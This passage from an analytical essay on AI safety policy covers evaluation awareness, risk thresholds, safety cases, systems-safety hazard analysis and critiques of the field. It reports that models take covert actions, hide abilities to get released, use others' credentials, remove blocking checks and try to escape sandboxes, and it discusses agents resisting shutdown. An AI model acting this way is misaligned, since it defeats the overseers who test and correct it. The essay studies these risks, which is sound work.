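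Anthropic also checks inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

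Experiments that alter a model's reasoning suggest that recognising a test can change its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers inserted such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies in which the size and direction of this effect varied between models, and one in which adding or removing the reasoning hardly changed the answers of openly available models. Because the effect varies, developers cannot correct their test results with a fixed safety margin.

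A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 assessment of its own risks, said a model could hide dangerous abilities during a test, either on human instructions or by its own choice, and might do so to improve its chances of release.

Developers have responded by making tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, describes a method that predicted rates of misbehaviour in real use before release. Models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use. OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying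 to leave an isolated environment. Simulated deployment is well suited to misbehaviour frequent enough to measure, and adversarial search to rare failures that a clever tester can provoke. Neither method estimates the probability of an action that a system would take only once, in a situation that testers cannot safely create.

### How much risk to accept

A decision to deploy also requires a limit on acceptable risk. Some industries set one and then fail to show that they have met it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that aviation demands a very low failure probability for software and, because nobody can demonstrate it, accepts other evidence that is not enough. Requirements have become stricter without better ways to check them. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, and the limit for a later reactor design was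 once in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini thought society had more honest choices than overstating the technical evidence. It could refuse to deploy the system, deploy it while admitting that confidence is limited, or set a looser requirement, at least at first. Each is a political decision about acceptable risk.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that a direct limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capabilities, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to decide which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, and then base most decisions on those capabilities.

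Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that estimates of existential risk should guide policy at all. In a 2024 essay they argued that there are three ways to arrive at a probability, and that none of them works here. Insurers count past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a theory of how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, but forecasters would have to make a huge number of predictions about very rare events before anyone could check who is good at them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record on ordinary questions, put it at about 0.4%. If the limit on acceptable risk were 1%, the two groups would reach opposite decisions.

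This is a strong argument against treating either figure as a measurement. But a cap on risk requires only good grounds for believing that the risk is below it, not a precise estimate. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody has shown that it is low enough. The disagreement is then about who has to provide the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want governments to impose costly restrictions based on unreliable numbers, whereas the constrained problem rules out any policy that has not been shown to meet the cap.

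### Agents that nobody can test safely

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that tests are unlikely to be both safe and informative for sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods to achieve a goal. They were especially concerned with agents trained to maximise reward, which have an incentive to stop people from withholding it. A test of such an agent is conclusive only if the agent has a real chance to escape human control, which makes the test dangerous. If the agent has no such chance, it may be capable enough to recognise this and behave well. They concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

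In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio and Russell signed it. The statement covers all superintelligence, not only agents that plan over long periods, and sets no numerical limit. It does not specify how scientists would reach that consensus without the experiments the ban would prevent. The obvious candidates for evidence are proofs about simplified systems, tests of weaker ones and better theories of how training shapes goals.

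### When a safety measure raises the risk

Even a measure that works may be harmful if it leads people to build something more dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. A bystander could hand the climber some chalk, which improves the grip. The climber would then get higher before falling, and a fall that would have broken an ankle would be fatal. The argument for AI has four premises:

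1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before the first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not introduce the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not apply this conclusion to every precaution. Labels on medicine bottles, for instance, do not make medicines more dangerous over time.

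The argument's strength depends on whether the damage a failure would cause ever stops growing. Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, and the damage doubles with each further year of development. The table gives the average damage from the first failure, counting a period without failure as zero.

| Chance of failure each year | If development never stops | If development stops after three years |
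|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | No upper limit | 0.6 |

If development continues forever, every safety improvement makes the first failure worse. If development stops after three years, a modest improvement still does harm, but a large one cuts the expected damage almost in half. The argument is much stronger against weak safety measures with no ceiling on capability than against strong measures with one. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow.

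Optimists deny the first premise of Cappelen and colleagues' argument and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards sometimes fail, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Others propose limiting the damage from failures instead of preventing them, but Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles. They make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and limit the damage, such as handles on a rock face that a climber can grab during a fall.

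The third reply is that people should not judge safety measures by the first failure alone, because they may learn from it and AI may do a great deal of good before it happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, although they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a severe first failure would permanently stop AI from growing more powerful. Their definition of failure involves at least 10,000 deaths, so a policy of allowing early failures would mean a terrible loss of life even if the argument were sound.

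### What laws and companies require in late 2026

No law in force sets a maximum permitted chance of catastrophe. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In the European Union, the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. These laws mostly require developers to state their own standards and show their evidence, and none requires proof that a system is safe.

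Developers argue for the safety of a system in documents called safety cases, and have started to let outsiders examine the evidence. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

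- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The claims cover training, tests, real use and monitoring, so the case does not depend on tests alone. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

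Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if choosing among five equally likely ones. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

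Like the compromise that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed, OpenAI's plan limits something that developers can measure. A developer can calculate perplexity precisely from ordinary text, without experiments on disasters, but perplexity is harder to connect to danger. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its prediction of text. Most models of catastrophe involve agents trained this way, including the one that holds a card in front of the camera and the one that refuses to be shut down.

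## The objection that mathematics cannot settle what is safe

Proofs, tests and limits on perplexity can show whether a system meets a standard, but people have to choose the standard. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot make this choice. They consider "safe" a vague term, and argue that researchers who define it exactly are making a political decision on behalf of everyone the system affects.

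### Three accounts of vagueness

The word "safe" is vague in the same way as "heap". If someone removes sand from a heap one grain at a time, eventually no heap is left, but nobody can point to the grain that made the difference. Similarly, if engineers cut a system's yearly chance of disaster from one in two to one in a billion in tiny steps, nobody can point to the step at which it became safe. Dobbe and colleagues describe three philosophical explanations of such puzzles and link each to an approach to AI.

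| Account of vagueness | What it implies about the heap | Related approach to AI | Feedback that developers rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact number of grains makes a heap, but nobody knows it | Treat human values as definite but unknown | People's observed choices |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nothing in the world favours one cut-off over another | Accept that no single scheme can capture all human values | People's refusal of a system |
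| Semantic indeterminism | Each community sets its own cut-off by how it uses the word | Agree on workable definitions, such as measures of fairness | Whether outcomes are equitable |

They place research on existential risk under epistemicism, the view that anyone who hesitates between two very different options is missing information, because one of the options must be better or the two must be equal. They have in mind research on machines that learn a reward function from human behaviour, which assumes that a definite set of human preferences exists for the machine to find. They connect this with expected utility theory, whose first axiom requires a person to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent. They also cite the philosopher William MacAskill, who has proposed rules for acting when one is unsure which moral theory is correct.

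Dobbe and colleagues think that each approach leaves something out. Observing people's choices misses what their behaviour does not reveal, and it may require intrusive surveillance. Refusal can stop a facial recognition system, but it is unclear whether it can lead to anything better on its own. A measure of fairness may differ from what people outside computer science mean by the word.

### Options on a par

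Their alternative begins with the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls a decision between such options a hard choice.

Suppose a government must decide whether to release a medicine-designing AI system for one year. Everybody agrees that the system will save 20,000 lives and has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction.

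- Someone who counts only people alive today expects the system to cost 8,000 lives, which is less than the 20,000 it saves, and would release it.
- Someone who also counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives expects a loss of ten billion, and would refuse.
- Someone who applies Price's limit of one in ten million finds the risk ten times too high.
- Someone who thinks a government may not gamble with the lives of foreigners who had no say would refuse at almost any odds.

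More data could improve the estimate of one in a million, but it would not show which of these people is right.

A minister who has heard all four arguments may still be unable to decide. If release and refusal were exactly equal in value, saving one extra life would make release better. But a minister who could not decide at 20,000 lives will probably still be undecided at 21,000. Philosophers who believe in parity take such cases as evidence that the options were never equal. An epistemicist can explain the same behaviour by saying that the minister is very unsure which option is better, and that a thousand extra lives hardly reduces the doubt.

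One could try to settle the matter by weighting each moral view by the probability that it is correct. Release gains 12,000 lives on the view that counts only the living and loses ten billion on the view that counts future people, so the calculation favours refusal if the second view has more than about a one in 830,000 chance of being right. This result depends on measuring both views in lives and treating a life as worth the same on each. Dobbe and colleagues deny that such a common scale exists before people have deliberated and agreed on one.

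Their argument conflates vagueness with conflict between people. Chang's hard choices face a single person, but Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups whose members differ in interests and power. A patient who wants the medicine and a citizen who fears the risk may each rank the options clearly. Their conflict would remain even if every word in the debate had a sharp meaning, so the case for political deliberation holds even if epistemicism is true.

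### Feedback, dissent and the choice not to build

Dobbe and colleagues want developers to open channels through which the people a system affects can change its design. They identify a dilemma at each stage of development, and the medicine system would face all of them:

- **Setting the problem.** Developers must include enough people to make the decision legitimate, yet still reach a decision.
- **Choosing what to model.** If the model omits hospitals' growing dependence on the system, nobody can raise that danger in the model's terms. If it covers everything, it may need data that patients do not want to share.
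- **Optimising.** The team has to divide limited time between checking the system against its specification and checking how it works in real hospitals.
- **Putting the system to use.** People need to be able to leave the system or to object to it and be heard.

Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Dobbe and colleagues regard dissent as the form of feedback particular to democracies, because it shows that a rule needs changing and keeps decision-makers willing to experiment. If people still object and no consensus emerges, Dobbe and colleagues want the option of not designing the system to remain open. The constrained control problem also includes this option, but uses it when no available policy meets the cap.

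This proposal works best for harms that people can survive and complain about. Nobody can opt out of extinction, and future generations cannot object. Because objections after an irreversible step come too late, people would have to object before deployment, when the evidence is weakest. Dobbe and colleagues also give no rule for when an objection should block a system. If any one person could veto the medicine system, no government would ever release it, but a majority vote would let the majority impose the risk on everyone else.

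### How far the objection reaches

The objection is most damaging to machines that learn preferences. The off-switch game's model of human error implies that an action a person allows half the time has a value of exactly zero. A machine that used this model to interpret an undecided minister, who would choose release half the time, would mistake parity for equality. It would infer that release and refusal are equally good, and would treat one more life saved as a reason to release the system.

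Researchers could correct this error, because incomplete preferences can be treated mathematically, as Thornley's work on shutdown shows. But formal methods can describe a hard choice without resolving it. A machine that represented the minister's preferences correctly would rank neither option above the other, and somebody would still have to choose.

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* extends the criticism to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, and calls for people to negotiate safety criteria in the setting where they use the model. It describes favorably a newer method that lets raters experience the later consequences of an exchange before they judge it. This method gives raters better information but does not change who does the rating.

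Strategies that need only a list of outcomes to avoid are less exposed, because people agree more easily on what to avoid, as Critch and Krueger argued. A cautious designer can also deal with borderline cases by including them. If H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ are the harm sets that n different people would draw, a policy can satisfy everyone by staying out of their union:

> H = H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ Hₙ.

An operator who keeps the water two metres below the brim never needs to know exactly how much spilled water makes a flood.

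But the union of different people's harm sets can grow until it contains every possible future. Bostrom's idea of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Someone who accepts this might put a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI in the harm set, while someone else might include every world that contains superintelligence. No policy could then satisfy both. Restricting the harm set to extinction restores agreement, but it leaves out the other catastrophes.

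Even with a perfect list of catastrophes, someone must still choose the cap, ε. Every strategy in the programme needs this number, and none of the theorems determines it. The four people who disagreed about the medicine system all counted extinction as a catastrophe and accepted the same odds, yet they reached different decisions. Dobbe and colleagues criticised the learning of values, but their criticism applies at least as well to the choice of ε.

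### Safety in organisations

Dobbe and colleagues' idea of safety as a control problem for people and organisations comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson helped to found. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson's example of a safety constraint, that the power must never be on when the access door is open. A lock can enforce this constraint, but so can a trained technician, an inspector or a manager who stops work when someone breaks the rule. An accident happens when the constraint is missing or is not enforced.

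Leveson also separates safety from reliability, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help its owners persecute people. Conversely, pilots can safely use unreliable weather forecasts because they get fresh measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the categories AI researchers use with real accidents. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian while she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did so. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Two years earlier,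 a Tesla on autopilot had failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky, and its driver died in the crash. He could have overridden the system, but he had come to rely on it too much to react.

Both cars had something like an off switch, and neither person used it in time. Theorems about corrigibility show that a machine will obey a shutdown command, but not whether anyone will give one. If a machine obeys 99% of shutdown commands and its operators give one in 70% of the cases that call for it, the machine stops in about 69% of those cases. Perfect obedience would raise that figure to 70%, whereas operators who acted in 90% of cases would raise it to 89%.

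IBM's cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years, failed in a different way. Privacy laws kept its developers from getting patient records, so they trained it on guidelines and published studies. When a new drug transformed the treatment of some lung cancers, the evidence included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change the system's advice. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients.

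### Loss of control as a hazard analysis

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's method to people who supervise an AI system. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who controls what and the feedback they receive. For each control action, such as shutting the system down, the analyst asks what would happen if somebody failed to take it, took it needlessly, took it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

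Some of the causes Barrett and colleagues found are familiar from the theory, such as an AI that obeys only when doing so suits its goals. Others concern only the supervisors. A company may know that it should shut a system down but refuse because its revenue depends on the system. A government may relax a rule after several quiet years, taking the absence of accidents as proof that the rule was unnecessary. Managers may also grow complacent while the system changes, so that their understanding of it goes out of date. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to catch such gradual failures before an incident reveals them.

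They acknowledge that the method does not address alignment or whether to build more capable systems, and they leave open whether it would work for superintelligence. No hazard analysis can guarantee that it has found every hazard. They suggest one use that fits the control problem well. If designers cannot draw a control structure that would work, they have learned that they should not build the system.

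Raji and Dobbe want researchers to check their safety problems against real cases. That is good advice for cars, but the closest substitutes for real cases of irreparable harm to a civilisation are near misses and audits of failing procedures.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge a system's safety without knowing where and how people will use it. This is a serious objection to certificates that cover an AI model in isolation. Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree, so they ask for a model of the world as well as a specification. The remaining dispute is whether a world model can include how people behave, such as a manager who never checks the recordings.

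### Who writes the specification

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They wanted research on the risks of AI as part of a wider social system, including the question of whose idea of safety prevails. Stanford Ethics in Society reported on a workshop, co-organised by Lazar, where participants asked what would let people contest the rules that guide a model's training, as citizens can contest a constitution through lawsuits and civil disobedience.

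Barrett and colleagues point to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of fairness conditions for every possible set of voter preferences. It may therefore be impossible to combine many people's views into a single set of constraints without breaking one of those conditions.

The obstacle is smaller for the cap than for the whole specification. Suppose five representatives favour yearly limits of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in ten million, and zero. If each likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite, then 1 in 10,000 beats every alternative in a majority vote. Economists call this the median voter result. It gives a consistent choice, but it also exposes the fourth representative to a thousand times the risk they wanted to accept. The result does not address whether a majority may do that, which is a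 question about rights. A specification with many separate clauses has no single scale from strict to lenient, so majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme invited research on how groups could deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk, and on bargaining methods for people whose goals cannot be reconciled. Critch and Krueger devote much of ARCHES to systems that serve several people or institutions. They argue that developers who can share control of one system have less reason to race each other, and that a committee is less likely than an individual to take a reckless gamble.

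Russell argues that machines need not impose one set of values, because they need not adopt any. In *Human Compatible*, a machine learns to predict what each person wants, and learning a murderer's preferences does not make it murderous. But it still has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Russell starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the machine rank all options consistently, and the machine respects any preference that everybody shares, then its score must be a weighted sum of everyone's scores. The theorem does not determine the weights, and it assumes that people can rank all options, which rules out parity.

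Harsanyi also assumed that people agree about the facts. Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell studied what happens when they do not. Suppose two governments jointly instruct a machine with equal influence, and one thinks a warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing while the other thinks 10%. Each expects to be right, so both would accept a deal that gives more influence to the better forecaster. If the sign appears, the influence shifts to nine to one, and a second independent sign with the same odds would make it 81 to one. The government that guessed wrong agreed to this, but it has almost no say left, and that loss may itself be irreparable if the machine controls anything important.

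### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the subject itself. In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that the movement to build general AI has roots in eugenics and uses the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. They urged researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which safety protocols can be developed, which is close to Dobbe's advice. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the field's culture to cybernetics and transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. An editorial in *Nature*, to which Price replied, called for people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

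The history of an idea does not show whether it is true, but the claim that the idea diverts attention can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

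Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, with 4,800 participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was far from significant. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

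This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. However, Gebru and Torres are mainly concerned with institutions, and the experiments did not measure how governments, foundations or laboratories divide their money. Five headlines also cannot show the effect of years of coverage.

Indifference may be the greater problem for people who campaign about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, whereas people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for dropping the division between these concerns and judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. The mathematics permits this, since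 a control problem can cap several harms at once, but the efforts still compete for researchers' time and money.

### Obedient systems in dangerous hands

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, thinks the programme has concentrated on the wrong danger. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic problem with superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or machines use that power. A corrigible system accepts correction from whoever is in charge, and that person may want a catastrophe. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse. It had chemical and biological weapons programmes, and its attacks killed dozens of people. If a hundred million people had a superintelligence that did whatever they asked, and one in ten million had such aims, about ten people would be using it to try to cause a disaster.

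Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but anyone with a copy of the model can undo that training. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen compares building a safe AI system to making matches that cannot start a dangerous fire. Societies leave matches as they are and guard against fires with fire-resistant materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014.

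Nielsen also argues that much alignment work makes matters worse, because it produces systems that customers want to use, which speeds up development and leads to dangerous discoveries sooner. Chalk has a similar effect in Cappelen and colleagues' example, where it helps a climber reach a more dangerous height. Nielsen still wants to prevent systems from escaping control, but regards that as one case of a larger problem.

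A reader of a repost of Nielsen's 2025 essay replied that developers could align a superintelligence to a principle such as never creating technology that human institutions cannot handle. Such an aligned system would refuse dangerous orders, including its owner's. Nielsen answers that somebody else will build a superintelligence without the principle, because armies and open-source groups will want systems without such limits.

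The argument is strong against research that aims only at obedience. It is weaker against a cap on the risk of catastrophe, because a pandemic in the set of harmful outcomes counts as harm no matter who ordered it. Bengio's guardrail, for example, estimates the chance of harm regardless of who wants it. But the cap would have to cover every copy of every capable system, and someone would have to enforce it.

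Enforcement brings back the question of who decides. Nielsen observes that surveillance has been essential to progress in fire, nuclear and aviation safety, and that it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Nielsen wants protections that do not depend on trusting an authority. One possibility is encryption that allows a laboratory's synthetic DNA order to be checked for dangerous sequences without revealing the rest of the order. Nielsen thinks nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system on such principles.
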